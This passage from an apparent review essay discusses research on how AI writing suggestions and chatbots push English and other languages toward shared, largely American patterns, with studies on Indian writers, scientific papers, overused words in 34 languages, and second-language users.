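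Part of this similarity comes from subject matter, since two essays about Christmas are more alike than one about Christmas and one about Diwali, whatever their style. Agarwal and colleagues also examined how people described things in the essays, and they conclude that the suggestions changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. The experiment measured only texts written with suggestions on the screen, so it leaves open whether the Indian participants would have written differently the next day without the model.

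Published science shows a similar convergence. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) compares papers from outside the United States with American papers that show no sign of AI help. After 2022, foreign papers written with AI assistance became more similar to the American ones than unassisted foreign papers from the same journal and year did. This difference between assisted and unassisted papers had not been growing before ChatGPT, and it appeared across scientific fields. A shift in topics is an unlikely explanation because the comparison is within journals. The result covers only assisted papers, so it can't show that scientists abroad have changed the English they write without AI.

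### Languages other than English

Most research on this subject concerns English. The broadest exception is *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, which examines news. To find the words that GPT-4.1 mini overuses in each language, the study had the model complete up to 100,000 half-sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the originals. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the originals.

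The overused words had similar meanings across languages. Verbs for emphasizing or highlighting were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns for importance or priority in 20, and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18. The languages include some from unrelated families, so shared ancestry can't explain the overlap. A model's writing seems to have the same tendencies in every language.

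The study then took the 20 most overused words in each language and compared their frequency in newspapers in 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. The words became more common in 26 languages and rarer in eight. Their frequency rose by 15 percent on average, compared with a 4.5 percent fall for words that the model used as often as people did. Romanian had the largest rise, at 89 percent, followed by German at 71 and Czech at 50.

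These figures reflect several causes. Some newspapers now write or translate with models, and the comparison can't distinguish their output from the writing of journalists who have picked up the words. The pandemic also made 2020 and 2021 unusual years for news. In the ten languages with data going back to 2012, however, the increases after 2022 were larger than earlier shifts, so the pandemic is less likely to explain everything. The samples are so large that even trivial changes are statistically significant, as the study acknowledges, so the size of a change is more informative than its p-value.

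As with "delve into", more frequent use of such words need not reduce variety within a language. But if one model's habits spread through many languages, those languages could become more alike in what their speakers tend to say, even while each keeps its own words and grammar. According to the study, its results are consistent with this kind of pressure, but it did not measure variety within any single language.

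All 34 languages have software that can analyze their grammar and enough published news to fill a public collection. Most of the world's languages have neither. Model text could do the most damage in these languages because they have so little other text. Suppose that speakers of a small language have put 10 million words online and that translation programs add 5 million more. A third of the text available to train the next model would then be machine-translated. The same 5 million words would have no effect in English. *Losing our Tail, Again* argues that rare forms can vanish in this way, as models translate into their own most common patterns and later models learn from the result. This possibility still needs to be measured. Wikipedia editions in small languages such as Greenlandic would be a good place to do so, because their edit histories record when each passage was added.

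### Second-language writers

People who write in a second language may use a model to bring their writing closer to standard English. Dolezal and colleagues point out that such tools may let these writers, and people with limited literacy, take part in online discussion more fluently. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani add that promoting a standard language can reduce prejudice against people who use nonstandard dialects.

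In the experiment with Indian and American writers, suggestions cut the time Indian participants took to finish a text from 278 seconds to 180, a saving of 35 percent. Americans saved 30 percent, which was not significantly different. Agarwal and colleagues emphasize that Americans gained more from each suggestion they accepted, since the Indians had to accept more of them to write as fast, but the Indians' total saving was at least as large. Most of the Indian participants were university graduates who already wrote English well enough to work on an English-language website. People with weaker English might gain more, or might find it harder to notice when a suggestion doesn't match what they mean.

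Without a chatbot, writers often get other help. A scientist in Seoul who pays a copy editor also ends up with prose closer to American norms, as does a student whose supervisor rewrites the draft. Some of the movement toward American English in assisted papers may therefore come from chatbots doing, for less money, what copy editors already did for wealthier laboratories. To find out how much, researchers would have to compare papers polished by chatbots with papers polished by professional editors and papers that nobody polished.

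These gains have to be weighed against the loss of varieties that are not mistakes. Indian English has its own established words, such as "prepone" for moving a meeting to an earlier time. A tool that replaces "prepone" as if it were an error makes the writer sound more American without making the sentence clearer to a reader in Delhi. Convergence in vocabulary can also hide a writer's characteristics, as it did with age in the speeches, and second-language writers who rely most heavily on a model would lose the most of their own phrasing.

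The Brazilian learners who repeated Google Translate's English later used the "book cover" pattern more often, which for them was partly progress in English. A native speaker who picks up a chatbot's preferences replaces some existing habits, but a learner may have none to replace. Studies of uptake that pool the two groups would mix language learning with language change.
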